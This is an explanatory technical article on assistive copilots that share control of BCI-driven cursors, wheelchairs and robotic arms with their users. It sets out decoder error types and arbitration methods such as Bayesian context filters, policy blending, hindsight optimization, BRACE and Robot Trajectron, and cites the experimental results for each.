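# Shared control with a noisy intent decoder: how assistive copilots guard against misread commands

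## How a decoded command reaches a machine, and how it goes wrong

A brain-computer interface (BCI) measures brain activity and turns it into commands for a device, such as a cursor, a wheelchair or a robotic arm. Most BCI research aims to help people who have lost control of their muscles but can think as before. *Non-Invasive Brain-Computer Interfaces* (Edelman, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lists three main groups: people with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells behind movement), spinal cord injury and stroke. Some of them still produce weak muscle signals, which related devices also read.

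In every such device, a program called the intent decoder uses a noisy recording to infer what the user wants, and it is often wrong. Many systems therefore add a copilot, an autonomous agent that shares control of the device with the user. A group at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) tested one with a cursor and a robotic arm.

### What the sensors measure

Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. It is cheap and needs no surgery. Users commonly give commands by motor imagery, which is imagining a movement such as closing the left hand. Making or imagining a movement weakens two brain rhythms, at roughly 8–13 and 14–30 cycles a second. For hand movements, this happens mostly on the opposite side of the brain. The imagined movement need not resemble the command. *Gated Uncertainty-Aware Runtime Dual Invariants for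 Neural Signal-Controlled Robotics* (Kim and Parker Jones, 2025) maps imagined movement of the left hand to "grasp", the right hand to "release", the feet to "move" and the tongue to "rotate".

Implanted electrodes sit closer to the source of the signal. Arrays that penetrate the brain pick up the firing of single neurons or small groups, while grids on its surface record the summed activity of many thousands. Surgeons can also place a stent with electrodes inside a large blood vessel of the brain. *Signal properties and stability of a chronically implanted endovascular brain computer interface* reports that in five people with paralysis who had such a stent, signals during attempted movement stayed distinguishable from signals at rest over a year.

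Muscle sensors (electromyography, EMG) record the electrical activity of muscles. *Longevity of continuous prosthetic finger control using implanted electromyographic signals without recalibration* (Lee, Cubillos and colleagues, 2026) reports that sensors on the skin mainly support control of grips and need frequent recalibration. Where muscle signals are strong, they are far easier to read than EEG. In *NeuroCommitSSM*, Sultan, Sangani and colleagues (2026) trained a decoder to tell action from rest while people reached for household objects. On people who were not in its training data, it scored 0.942 with muscle sensors alone and 0.785 with EEG alone, where 0.5 is chance. But these participants could move their arms, and someone with paralysis may have little muscle activity to record.

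### From signal to motor

Software first cuts the recording into windows. Andrikopoulos and Mehrkanoon (2026), in *EEG-MFTNet*, used windows of four seconds from 32 electrodes at 250 readings a second, which makes 32,000 numbers per window. After some filtering, the decoder, often a small neural network, computes one score for each possible command. A formula known as softmax then turns the scores into probabilities: it raises the number e to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of all of them. Scores of 2.0, 1.0, 0.5 and 0.1 for grasp, release, move and rotate become 57%, 21%, 13% and 9%. The decoded command is the most probable one, here "grasp", and its probability of 57% is the decoder's confidence. (Whether such guesses are in fact right 57% of the time is a matter of calibration, which is often poor.)

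The four probabilities always add up to 100%, so a decoder with only these four options still ranks one of them highest when the user is resting. A system that should stay still while the user rests needs an extra option for rest, a separate rest detector, or a rule later in the pipeline.

This matters most when users can act at any time. Padfield, Camilleri and colleagues (2022) found in *A Comprehensive Review of Endogenous EEG-Based BCIs for Dynamic Device Control* that 54 of 66 published studies let users do so in at least part of their tests. The remaining systems accept commands only during fixed intervals, which makes decoding easier but movement jerky. A wheelchair that decodes the user's intent 16 times a second moves more smoothly, but each reading could start it by mistake.

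The decoded command then goes to arbitration, the rule that decides how much the user's command and the agent's choice each count. Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications*, give the common formula:

final command = (1 − α) × user's command + α × agent's command

Suppose the decoded command is 10 cm per second to the left, the agent's choice is 10 cm per second forward, and α is 0.3. The arm then moves left at 7 cm per second and forward at 3 cm per second. Before or after this step, a gate may block the command, and the device then carries out a fallback action, such as halting. Commands that aren't blocked go to the motors. Farhadi and colleagues put the time from signal to decoded command at 100 to 200 milliseconds for natural interaction.

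The value of α in the same formula distinguishes shared control from related schemes. Under direct control, α is always 0. The user steers every movement, which keeps the user in control but is slow and tiring. When control switches back and forth between the user and the agent, α jumps between 0 and 1. If the user picks a goal, such as a particular cup, and hands it to a fully autonomous robot, α is 1 from then on. Under shared control, the user's command and the agent's policy together determine the movement, and α can change from moment to moment. Terminology varies, and Farhadi and colleagues treat all of these except direct control as forms of shared autonomy.

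### Four kinds of error

At any moment the user intends either a particular command or nothing, and the device receives either a command or nothing. Three kinds of error are therefore possible in a single window, and a fourth appears only across several windows.

A *misclassified command* occurs when the user intends one command and the device receives another. Researchers record these in a confusion matrix, a table with a row for each intended command and a column for each decoded one. The pattern of errors matters as well as their total. Kim, Ballyk and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond Accuracy* that EEG decoders confuse the left and right hands more readily than the feet and tongue. They simulated a reaching task with five decoders that were each correct 50% of the time but had different confusion matrices. The penalty for heading for the wrong target differed about sevenfold between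 the best and the worst. Repeated readings soon reveal the true goal if a decoder's mistakes are scattered, but they hardly help if it gives nearly the same mix of answers for two goals.

A *false activation* is a movement that starts when the user intends none. Sultan and colleagues count these per 1,000 windows of rest, or about four minutes, since a new window begins every quarter of a second. A plain EEG decoder they used for comparison produced 25.7, or about six per minute of rest, even with a filter against brief spikes.

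A *missed command* occurs when the user intends an action but the device receives no command. The matching measure is coverage, the share of intended actions that get through. Sultan and colleagues use a lenient version, which counts an attempt as covered if any command passes during it, right or wrong.

*Rapid flipping* means that the decoded command keeps changing while the user's intention stays the same. Kim and Parker Jones measure it over the last ten outputs, which cover a tenth of a second, by computing the fraction of the nine steps at which the top command changed. Ordinary accuracy figures can hide this error. If researchers score a whole attempt by majority vote, a decoder that flips throughout but is right in 60% of the windows gets the same score as one that is right in every window.

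Some of these errors do much more harm than others. Suppose a robotic arm's gripper is beside a full cup of hot tea. If the arm misses the command to grasp, the user loses a few seconds and tries again. If it starts to move while the user is talking to a friend, it may knock the cup over. Once the gripper holds the cup, misreading "move" as "rotate" pours the tea out, and misreading it as "release" drops the cup. Flipping between left and right shakes the cup without bringing it nearer to the user's mouth. A designer who considers a spill twenty times worse than a repeated attempt should accept up to twenty missed commands to prevent one spill. That ratio depends on the situation, though. A mistaken "release" does no harm when the gripper is empty, while missing a command to pull back may cause a spill if the arm is already pushing against the cup.

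### How often decoders are right

Two recent experiments measured EEG accuracy in closed-loop tests, in which the user sees the device move and can respond. In *EEG-based brain-computer interface enables real-time robotic hand control*, Ding, Udompanyawit and colleagues (2025) asked 21 able-bodied people with BCI experience to imagine moving single fingers of one hand, while a robotic hand moved whichever finger the decoder picked. In *Adaptive Neural Reorganization Enables Real-Time Finger-Level Robotic Control*, Ding, Karrenbach and colleagues (2026) gave the same task to nine stroke survivors new to BCIs, who did about as well after training.

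Most other figures come from recorded signals, so no user could react to the decoder's output. They include those from *BrainPilot* (2026), in which AI agents designed the decoder, and *Taming foundation model with invariance-oriented pre-training for broad-spectrum EEG analysis* (2026), which adapts a large pre-trained EEG model to the task.

| Work | Test | Commands | Chance | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
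| Ding and colleagues, able-bodied users | live | 2 fingers | 50% | 80.6% |
| | live | 3 fingers | 33% | 60.6% |
| Ding and colleagues, stroke survivors | live | 2 fingers | 50% | 83.5% |
| | live | 3 fingers | 33% | 61.4% |
| Andrikopoulos and Mehrkanoon | recorded, later days | left or right hand | 50% | 58.9% |
| *BrainPilot* | recorded, second session | hands, feet, tongue | 25% | 62.0% |
| *Taming foundation model* | recorded | 4 imagined movements | 25% | 63.7% |
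| Kim and Parker Jones | recorded, later session | hands, feet, tongue | 25% | 27–46% |

The last row shows how weak decoders perform. It does not represent the state of the art, since *BrainPilot* reached 62.0% on the same public data set.

Implants do much better. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) describes a man with ALS who used four implanted arrays at home for more than 3,800 hours to speak through text and control his computer. When he read prompted sentences with his voice, the decoder correctly identified over 99% of the words from a vocabulary of 125,000.

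### Why decoders err

Wang, Song and colleagues (2026) explain in *Non-Invasive Brain-Computer Interfaces* that the skull and the fluid around the brain weaken and blur EEG signals before they reach the electrodes, and that blinks, muscle activity and electrical equipment add noise. Commands that use overlapping brain areas are the hardest to decode. In the stroke study, the decoder most often mistook the index finger for the thumb. A bigger network is unlikely to fix this. When the same laboratory tried one on the able-bodied users' recordings, accuracy rose by only 1.2 points for two fingers and 1.5 for three, which suggests that the signal itself limits accuracy.

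Accuracy also varies widely between people. Andrikopoulos and Mehrkanoon's 58.9% average includes some participants who consistently passed 90% and others who stayed below 55%, close to a coin toss. Wang and colleagues cite an older data set in which 53.7% of people could not control a BCI by motor imagery. Only about a tenth failed with methods that read the brain's response to flashing or flickering images, so the choice of signal can matter as much as the decoder.

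The third cause is drift, the change in a person's signals between sessions and even within one. Electrodes shift on the scalp, and users get tired or think of the movement a little differently. Kim and Parker Jones's decoders scored 51–59% in validation but only 27–46% in the final test. One remedy is to retrain the decoder on data from the same day. This clearly helped the able-bodied users in the finger experiments, but the gain among the stroke survivors was not statistically significant.

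Signals from implants also drift. *Long-term unsupervised recalibration of cursor-based intracortical brain–computer interfaces* (Wilson, Stein and colleagues, 2025) analysed 73 sessions over five years from one man who moved a cursor with an implant. The team trained a decoder on one session, applied it to another, and measured its bias, a constant push in a direction the user did not intend. Within a session, the bias averaged 24% of the signal the user produced at full effort. After one to two weeks the median was 79%, which makes control "almost impossible". Software can correct such a bias fairly easily. Changes in which directions of movement the neurons respond to are harder to correct, because the decoder needs retraining. The causes of drift include movement of the array, wear of the device and changes in the neurons themselves.

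### Ten commands in a row

Fetching a cup takes a series of commands. If a decoder is right 70% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets ten commands in a row right only 2.8% of the time (0.7¹⁰). At 80.6%, the live accuracy for two fingers, that rises to about 12%. A decoder would need 93% accuracy on each command to complete all ten without a mistake half the time.

Real errors cluster in bad sessions and in certain users, so they are not independent. A decoder that is right 95% of the time on good days and 45% on bad days also averages 70% if the two are equally common, yet it completes about 30% of ten-command runs, nearly all of them on good days. Users can also correct mistakes, except those that cannot be undone, such as spilling tea. If every wrong command merely undoes one right one, a user with a 70% decoder needs 25 commands on average to get ten steps ahead.

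The speech implant shows the same effect in daily life. The man's sentences averaged about eleven words. At 99% accuracy per word, about 90% of sentences should be fully correct, and at the 96.5% he reached when mouthing words silently, about 68%. In everyday use, only 53.3% were fully correct at first. Earlier, weaker versions of the decoder, fatigue and long utterances explain part of the gap, but prompted tests still overstated how well the decoder worked in ordinary use.

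Better decoders alone will not close this gap soon, at least for EEG, so designers add safeguards between the decoder and the motor. A copilot can weigh the decoded command against the surroundings, giving little weight to a faint "left" when the only cup is on the right. The system can decode only the goal and leave the movement to the copilot. A confidence gate lets a command through only if its probability is high enough. A waiting rule holds the device still until the evidence for a command has lasted for some time. A risk filter blocks commands that it predicts will cause harm, whatever the user intended. The user can also veto a movement that has gone wrong, either on purpose or through an error-related potential, a brain response to perceiving a mistake.

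## Weighing the decoded command against the surroundings

If a wheelchair has a wall on its right and the decoder outputs "right", a decoding error is more likely than a wish to hit the wall. An agent can use such context to correct a doubtful command before it reaches the motors. Bayes' rule is the standard way to combine the two sources:

P(command | output) ∝ P(output | command) × P(command)

P(command) is the prior, or how likely each command was from the context alone, before the decoder produced anything. P(output | command) is the likelihood, or how often the decoder gives this output when the user means that command. Designers can read the likelihood off the decoder's confusion matrix. The sign ∝ means that the products still need rescaling to add up to 100%.

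### A wheelchair filter from 2007

*Context-Based Filtering for Assisted Brain-Actuated Wheelchair Driving* (Vanacker, Millán and colleagues, 2007) describes an early filter of this kind. Twice a second, an EEG decoder gave probabilities for three commands: forward, left and right. A laser scanner on the front of the chair measured the distance to the nearest object in each of 180 directions. Software then accepted any gap wider than the chair plus a safety margin as an opening.

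The openings determined the context probabilities. At a crossing with openings ahead and to the left and a wall on the right, forward and left got 0.5 each and right got 0. After a 45-degree turn to the left, the chair pointed at the corner between the two openings, so forward dropped to 0 while left and right got 0.5 each. Between these positions the values changed gradually. The filter multiplied the two sets of probabilities and sent the command with the highest product to the motors:

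P(C) = P_EEG(C) × P_env(C)

Vanacker and colleagues call this a product operator. It gives the same answer as Bayes' rule if the decoder treats the three commands as equally likely beforehand. They preferred it to averaging because the decoder sometimes gave a high probability to the wrong command. Suppose that at the crossing the decoder outputs 0.8 for right, 0.15 for forward and 0.05 for left. Averaging these numbers with the context gives 0.40 for right and 0.325 for forward, so the chair turns into the wall. Multiplying gives 0 for right and 0.075 for forward, so the chair goes straight on. But a command that the context gives zero probability stays at zero, however high the decoder's probability for it.

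Two able-bodied people who were new to BCIs drove a simulated wheelchair over five days. They said aloud which way they wanted to go, so the researchers could compare each command with the intention behind it. The researchers switched the filter on and off between runs without telling the participants. On the first day, the decoder's top choice matched the intention 57% of the time for one participant and 47% for the other, where chance is 33%. Across all sessions, the filter improved the commands that reached the motors by 7.25% and 7.70%, and average speed rose by 18% and 23%.

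The gain did not last for the participant who became good at driving. The table shows how often this person reached the goal within four minutes.

| Day | Without filter | With filter |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40% | 80% |
| 3 | 67% | 86% |
| 4 | 60% | 80% |
| 5 | 100% | 60% |

These percentages are consistent with ten runs a day. If so, two failed runs account for the reversal on day 5. But the reversal agrees with the data on individual commands, where the filter also reduced accuracy when decoding was at its best.

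One cause was the prior, which assumed smooth forward driving. In unfiltered runs, participants had learned to turn around in a corridor when they faced the wrong way. When one of them tried this with the filter on, the filter discarded many of the turning commands. The team proposed using a model that adapts to each user's habits and finding a way to weaken the filter when decoding goes well.

### How an unusual command loses

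Suppose a robotic arm can move left, right, forward or back, and the only cup on the table is to the right. Given this context, the probability that the user means right is 0.85, and the probability for each other direction is 0.05. The decoder outputs "left" with probability 0.7 when the user means left and 0.1 when the user means another direction. The decoder now outputs "left".

| Command | Prior from context | Likelihood of the output "left" | Product | Share of total |
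|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.05 | 0.7 | 0.035 | 27% |
| Right | 0.85 | 0.1 | 0.085 | 65% |
| Forward | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.005 | 4% |
| Back | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.005 | 4% |

The arm moves right. This is the best choice given these numbers, but it overrides a user who wanted to go left, perhaps to push a book aside.

If the decoder's other errors follow the same pattern, the context also overrides "forward" and "back", so the arm moves right whatever the decoder outputs. Assuming the context probabilities are accurate, the arm does what the user wants 85% of the time, up from 70% with the decoder alone, but accuracy on the three less common commands falls from 70% to zero. Average accuracy doesn't show this drop, so uncommon commands are worth testing separately.

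Right wins because the context favours it over left by 17 to 1, while the output favours left over right by only 7 to 1. If a decoder's errors were spread evenly over the other commands, it would have to be correct more than 85% of the time for a single "left" to outweigh this context. A designer can also assign less extreme probabilities to the context. If right gets 0.55 and the others 0.15 each, the same output puts left ahead, at 55% to 29%.

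Repeating the command also helps. After two independent outputs of "left", the probability of left reaches 72% even with the original context. But successive EEG windows often overlap, and they are affected by the same drift and user fatigue. A system that treats them as independent will assign too high a probability to a repeated mistake.

### Blending the user's movement with the agent's

The wheelchair filter chooses among the user's possible commands. A copilot can instead predict the user's goal, calculate a movement towards it and blend that movement with the user's. Dragan and Srinivasa formalised this approach in 2013 as policy blending. It uses the arbitration formula from the previous section, but α, the copilot's share of the final command, now depends on its confidence in the goal. A simple version keeps α at 0 until one goal reaches a probability of 50%, then raises it linearly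 to 1 at 100%. The copilot therefore supplies a fifth of the movement at 60% confidence and four fifths at 90%. The user steers almost alone while the goal is unclear. Once it is clear, a misclassified command has little effect, but the user also has little control if they suddenly change their mind.

Averaging has a more basic flaw, which Song, Du and colleagues (2025) call the disagreement dilemma in *Robot Trajectron V2*. Suppose a pillar stands straight ahead of a robot. The user steers around it on the left, moving at 7 cm per second forward and 7 to the left. The agent plans to pass it on the right, at 7 forward and 7 to the right. Either path is safe, but with α at 0.5 the sideways parts cancel and the robot drives into the pillar at 7 cm per second. This setting is not rare, because a weight that rises with confidence passes through 0.5.

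### Choosing the action with the lowest expected cost

Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell (2015), in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization*, avoid committing to one predicted goal. Their agent keeps a probability for every possible goal, based on the user's inputs so far, and picks the action a with the lowest value of

Σ P(g) × Q_g(a)

where the sum runs over all goals g. Q_g(a) is the cost of taking action a now and then doing whatever is best for goal g. Imagine two cups, one ahead to the left and one ahead to the right, and let the cost be the seconds needed to finish.

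| Next move | If the user wants the left cup | If the user wants the right cup | Expected cost at 50/50 | Expected cost at 80/20 for left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 8 | 12 | 10 | 8.8 |
| Forward | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Right | 12 | 8 | 10 | 11.2 |

When both cups are equally likely to be the goal, the agent moves forward, which brings the arm closer to both. It turns left only when the left cup's probability exceeds 75%. The agent can therefore help before it has identified the goal, when confidence-based blending would do almost nothing.

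In the pillar example, the method compares whole actions and never averages two together. Hitting the pillar is bad for every goal, so "forward" gets a low score, while "left" and "right" both get high ones. The score can also depend on the user's command, so the side the user prefers can break the tie.

That protection exists only if the costs account for obstacles. If the cost is just the straight-line distance to each goal, the direction that reduces expected cost fastest is the average of the directions to the goals, weighted by their probabilities. The copilot is then averaging again, which leads to the same collision.

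An exact solution would require finding the single plan with the lowest average cost, given that the goal may stay uncertain for some time, and this is usually intractable. *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (2017) describes the method's shortcut, which is to find the best plan for each goal separately and then average their costs. This assumes that all uncertainty will disappear at the next step, and it never overestimates the true cost. The calculation therefore assigns no value to learning more about the goal, even when the decoder is poor and pausing for another reading may be wise. The agent also needs a list of possible goals, and any object missing from the list has a probability of zero.

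Javdani and colleagues compared their method with one that predicts the user's goal and then blends the user's input with autonomous control toward that goal. Users finished faster and gave fewer inputs with Javdani's method, but their ratings were mixed because some disliked giving up control for speed.

Crowded scenes cause more trouble for hindsight optimization. *Robot Trajectron V3* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested it in simulated scenes with 10 to 20 possible grasps each. Nearby grasps kept attracting the arm and trapping it on the way to the intended one. With a simulated user who often repeated the previous command, the success rate was 80% without help and 9% with hindsight optimization. In a real-world test, 21 people used a gamepad to steer an arm and grasp objects from a given side. They succeeded in 74.7% of trials with hindsight optimization and 78.6% without help.

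These comparisons come from a group with a rival method. In the group's navigation study, the hindsight optimization baseline supplied only the goal probabilities, and a separate system of attracting and repelling forces moved the robot. That system sometimes made the robot bounce in narrow passages, so some of the baseline's poor results are due more to those forces than to minimising expected cost.

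### Learning how much to help

Blending and hindsight optimization both treat the estimate of the goal as finished before arbitration begins. Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-end Optimization of Belief and Policy Learning in Shared Autonomy Paradigms*, train the two together in a system called BRACE. (They describe the weight in Dragan and Srinivasa's work as fixed, whereas Song and colleagues count it among the confidence-based ones.)

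In BRACE, a Bayesian module estimates the probability of each goal, and a pretrained expert policy proposes the agent's movement. A neural network then sets α from the robot's state, the probabilities of all the goals, and the surroundings, such as the distance to obstacles.

The Bayesian module treats the user as someone who mostly heads for the goal but makes mistakes. After each input, it multiplies every goal's probability by

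exp(−β × cost)

and rescales. The cost is 0.7 times the angle between the user's input and the straight line to the goal, plus 0.3 times a penalty for moving unusually fast or slowly. β expresses how reliable the inputs are, and the team set it to 10 after fitting it to 1,968 recorded cursor movements. To see how strong that is, take two targets 20 degrees apart and an input pointing straight at one of them. With angles in radians, this single input multiplies the odds in favour of that target by about 11. BRACE smooths the probabilities over time, which softens such jumps. On cursor movements held back for testing, the most probable goal was the right one 75% of the time a quarter of the way along the path, and 91% of the time at the halfway point.

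A β of 10 suits a user who can operate a controller by hand. At that value, an EEG decoder that mistakes left for right would shift the odds just as strongly in the wrong direction, so a brain-controlled version would need a much lower β, fitted to the decoder's errors.

Training runs in a loop. A simulated user produces an action, the Bayesian module updates the goal probabilities, and the network chooses α. The robot carries out the blended command and receives a reward, which adjusts both the network and the Bayesian module. The tasks get harder in five stages, from reaching a goal to avoiding obstacles when there are several plausible targets.

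A good estimate of the goal can still produce badly timed help, which is the argument for joint training. Farhadi and colleagues found that a module trained only to predict goals could be well calibrated and yet make the controller back off in narrow passages, where help matters most. Joint training shifts the probabilities towards values that lead to better control, but they may then no longer match how often the guesses are right. A designer should therefore recheck their calibration before using them in a confidence gate.

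The copilot succeeded in 94.9% of trials when its goal module was trained beforehand and then tuned jointly, 90.7% when it was trained jointly from scratch, and 81.5% when the module was frozen. Replacing the goal probabilities with equal values lowered success by 7.4% and made trials 27% longer.

The paper also justifies its design mathematically. Under certain assumptions, the best α falls as the goal becomes less certain and rises as the surroundings become more constrained. The main assumption is that extra help benefits the true goal more than the average goal. This assumption fails if the expert policy is bad.

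A second result supports using all the goal probabilities instead of only the most likely goal. Suppose the ideal α is 0.8 for one target and 0.2 for another, their probabilities are 60% and 40%, and the loss is the squared distance from the ideal. An agent that considers only the likelier target uses 0.8 and has an expected loss of 0.144. An agent that weights both targets by their probabilities uses 0.56 and has an expected loss of 0.086, which is 40% less. If the ideal α is the same for both targets, the advantage disappears. The formula printed in the theorem measures the loss compared with knowing the goal for certain, but a quadratic advantage over considering only one goal follows from the same assumptions. The result does not show that joint training is better. The evidence for that is the experiment with the frozen module.

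Twelve people then used BRACE to steer a cursor around obstacles with a gamepad. They also tried the task with no help, with a weight they set themselves, and with two earlier copilots, DQN and IDA. DQN learns to help without an explicit estimate of the goal, and IDA intervenes only when it rates the expert's action above the user's.

| Condition | Success | Time per trial |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 72.1% | 8.44 s |
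| Weight set by the user | 86.8% | 4.50 s |
| DQN | 89.8% | 5.62 s |
| IDA | 92.5% | 5.07 s |
| BRACE | 98.3% | 3.30 s |

On average, α started at 0.28 and rose to 0.74 as the goal became clearer. BRACE's interface also displayed the inferred goal and the current amount of help. Farhadi and colleagues attribute much of the users' satisfaction to this display.

When the team handicapped BRACE's expert policy so that the expert succeeded only 63% of the time on its own, BRACE still reached 90.5%, so it was not simply copying the expert. The user's input evidently made up for many of the expert's mistakes.

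Whether any of this carries over to brain signals is an open question, because Farhadi and colleagues trained BRACE on simulated human actions, tested it with a gamepad and left EEG to future work. In a simulated arm task, they modeled a noisy user by adding random disturbances to the correct action. BRACE reached 4.8 goals a minute, compared with 2.4 for the noisy user alone. But random disturbances scatter around the correct action and tend to cancel out over time. A decoder that keeps reading "right" as "left", or an implant whose signal has drifted to one side, produces errors that all go in the same direction, and smoothing doesn't remove them.

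### Handing control back when user and agent disagree

A user who changes their mind produces the same pattern as a decoder that makes a mistake: a command that conflicts with the agent's prediction. Some copilots settle such conflicts in the user's favour. Song, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Robot Trajectron*, predict where a robotic arm is heading from its recent position, speed and acceleration, then pull it towards the most likely object. To let the user escape this pull, they multiply its strength by a measure of agreement:

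agreement = max(cos θ, 0)

agent's weight = √(agreement × w)

Here θ is the angle between the user's command and the direction to the predicted object, and w grows with the object's probability up to a limit of 0.1. At that limit, the agent's weight is 0.32 when the two directions match and 0.22 when they differ by 60 degrees. At 90 degrees or more, the weight is 0 and the pull towards the object disappears. A second pull, along the predicted path, follows the same rule.

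Ten people using joystick buttons took 7.2 seconds with Robot Trajectron and 9.4 without it, and pressed fewer buttons. Another copilot, with the same type of goal estimator as Javdani and colleagues' system, did about equally well. The two copilots differed in a replay test of ten recorded movements in which the user switched to another object. Robot Trajectron detected the switch sooner and handled small amounts of added noise better. At 2 cm of noise, it did worse than the other copilot because it misread the noise as a change of goal.

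That weakness is serious for a brain-controlled arm, because a rule of this type dilutes small errors but lets the largest ones through. If the user wants to go right and the agent predicts this, but the decoder outputs "left", the angle between the two commands is 180 degrees. The agent's weight then drops to zero, and the wrong command passes through at full strength.

The same group abandoned the rule in its next system. The Robot Trajectron V2 paper criticises earlier copilots, including the group's own, for returning control once disagreement exceeds a threshold. A command beyond the threshold may still be noise, and there is no principled way to set the threshold.

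### Robot Trajectron V2

V2 returns to Bayes' rule but applies it to movements. From the robot's recent motion and a map of goals and obstacles, it predicts several distinct ways in which the user might continue, such as passing a pillar on the left or on the right. Each option has a probability, an average velocity and a spread. When a command arrives, V2 first updates the probability of each option according to how well the command fits it. Within an option, it then moves the predicted velocity towards the command:

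new velocity = predicted velocity + K × (command − predicted velocity)

K = (variance of the prediction) / (variance of the prediction + variance of the interface)

In the pillar example, V2 gives passing on the right a probability of 70% and passing on the left 30%, each at a sideways speed of 1 metre per second. The prediction and the interface both have a standard deviation of 0.3, so K is 0.5. Suppose the user steers left at 0.8. This command fits the left option far better, so that option's probability rises to almost 100% and the robot moves left at 0.9. Simply averaging the user's command with the option the agent initially rated more probable would have moved the robot right at 0.1, nearly straight at the pillar.

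V2 can override the user when K is low. If the standard deviation of the prediction shrinks to 0.05, K falls below 0.03 and the user's command has hardly any effect within that option.

As published, V2's step for choosing between left and right uses only the spread of each option and ignores the interface's noise, which matters when the decoder is poor. With a very noisy interface, say a standard deviation of 1, applying Bayes' rule in full would raise the probability of the left option to only 65% in this example, but V2's formula still gives nearly 100%. V2 may therefore switch sides too readily after a misread command.

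The group trained V2 to imitate a million simulated paths produced by path-planning software, but the model then reached a goal on its own in only 28% of test runs. Further training that rewarded reaching goals and penalized collisions raised this to 93%. Adding a final step that rejects any sequence of actions leading to a collision raised it to 100%.

V2 is also one of the few copilots of this type tested with live brain signals. Two monkeys, each with three implanted electrode arrays, steered a virtual robot to a target. In these tests, V2 took over completely for 150 milliseconds whenever the decoded command was about to cause a collision, so this part of V2 is a simple risk filter. A separate group of 26 people did a similar task with a keyboard.

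| Test | Success, direct control | Success with V2 |
|---|---|---|
| Two monkeys, fixed obstacle | 42.0% | 71.5% |
| One monkey, obstacle appears on the way | 57.1% | 79.4% |
| One monkey, target changes on the way | 79.7% | 67.4% |
| 26 people with a keyboard, several obstacles | 94.6% | 97.3% |

The large gains with obstacles make sense because the decoder's commands were too noisy to steer the robot smoothly around an obstacle, and without help the robot often got stuck against it. V2 supplied the curved path. It also had the positions of all possible targets, including some that the monkeys could not see. A copilot in an ordinary home would have to work out those positions from a camera.

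When the target changed, the same confidence lowered performance by 12 percentage points across nearly 1,800 trials. V2 had often settled on the original target by the time the monkey tried to turn, so it overrode the correction. The drop is the clearest evidence in this group of studies that a copilot can make a brain-controlled device worse.

The keyboard users showed a milder form of the problem. They had no collisions with V2, compared with a collision rate of 5.4% under direct control. But in 2.7% of trials with V2, they failed to arrive within 100 key presses, which never happened without help. V2 had either blocked an unusual way around an obstacle or held the robot near the wrong target. Song and colleagues attribute these failures to the software-generated training data, which lacked some of the routes that people take. Still, 19 of the 26 participants chose V2 as their favourite.

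### When the user has to fight the copilot

V3 extends the approach to grasping, where the arm must reach the right place at the right angle. In the test with 21 gamepad users, the success rate rose from 78.6% under direct control to 86.9% with V3. V3 also keeps the arm moving when the user gives no input, except close to an object. With a gamepad, it can safely treat a released stick as a signal to carry on. An EEG decoder can't detect a lack of input as clearly, and if it missed a command to change course, the arm would continue towards the wrong object.

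In one failed trial, the task was to grasp a pill bottle from the left, but V3 predicted a grasp from above. For almost 12 seconds the user tried to move away and change the angle, and each time the copilot pulled the arm back. The user got free only by persistently turning the gripper in another direction. That is possible with a gamepad, but someone whose decoder is right 60% of the time would struggle to send such consistent corrections.

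Song and colleagues suggest that a future copilot could reduce its help, or temporarily return to direct control, when its predictions repeatedly conflict with the user's commands. Waiting for repeated conflicts is safer than reacting to a single one, since scattered decoding errors rarely point the same way for long. Drift is an exception, because a decoder with a constant bias to the left would repeatedly conflict with a correct copilot, which would then hand full control to the faulty decoder. To tell whether the copilot or the decoder is wrong, the system needs information that does not pass through the decoder, such as a recent calibration check or a separate signal that the user is unhappy with the movement.

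## Decoding only the goal and leaving the movement to the agent

The copilots above correct a stream of movement commands while the user steers. In another design, the decoder only has to identify the user's goal, such as "the red cup", and the agent works out the path, the angle of the hand and when to close the gripper.

This changes how errors add up. A decoder that is right 70% of the time gets ten steering commands in a row right only 2.8% of the time. Suppose the same decoder picks the cup in a single reading instead, and the robot completes 95% of the grasps it begins. Then

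P(success) = P(goal read correctly) × P(agent completes the movement)

which is 0.7 × 0.95, or about 67%. The robot may still stray from its path, but it can correct itself with its camera and joint sensors, without the brain signal.

In most failures, the arm now successfully fetches the wrong object. This happens in 28.5% of attempts (0.3 × 0.95). Under direct control, a poor decoder makes the arm wobble, which at least warns the user, but a movement toward a misread goal is smooth and looks correct until the user notices where the arm is heading.

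The advantage also shrinks if the goal is hard to decode. *NOIR*, a robot system from 2023, let users choose goals through EEG and carried them out with a library of ready-made skills. According to its successor's paper, *NOIR 2.0* (2025), the first version identified the intended skill only 42% of the time with four options and 74% with two. With four options, even a robot that performed every skill perfectly would have started the wrong one in 58% of attempts. NOIR could also learn to predict the object and skill once a participant had done a task several times, which cut decoding time by 60%. This applies the context prior from the previous section to whole goals, so an unusual choice is again the most likely to be misread.

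### Early arms with implants and a camera

A group in Pittsburgh built an influential system partway between steering and choosing a goal. *Autonomy Infused Teleoperation with Application to BCI Manipulation* (Muelling, Venkatraman and colleagues, 2015) describes its engineering, and *Blending of brain-machine interface and vision-guided autonomous robotics improves neuroprosthetic arm performance* (Downey, Weiss and colleagues, 2016) gives fuller results. The two participants had tetraplegia (paralysis affecting the arms and legs) and implanted electrode arrays. They steered a robotic hand in three dimensions and opened or closed it. The system used a camera to match the objects on the table to a library of 3D models, each with grasp positions that the team had set in advance.

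Around each grasp position, the software drew an imaginary cone 25 cm long that widened away from the object. Steering the hand into the cone counted as choosing that object. From there, the copilot's share of the movement was

α = 1 / (1 + e^(11.6D − 6.9))

where D is the distance to the grasp position, scaled to run from 1 at the far end of the cone to 0 at the object. The copilot contributed 1% at the far end, 75% halfway and 99.9% at the object. The user still had to give the command to close the hand, but the system ignored that command until the hand was in position.

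The participants' main task was to move cubes onto a platform. The woman succeeded in 78% of trials with help and 22% without, and the man succeeded in 46% with help and none without. With the copilot, the woman's median path before the first grasp attempt fell from 2.04 to 0.70 metres, while the path for carrying the cube hardly changed. The copilot thus helped most in the last few centimetres before a grasp, where noise did the most harm.

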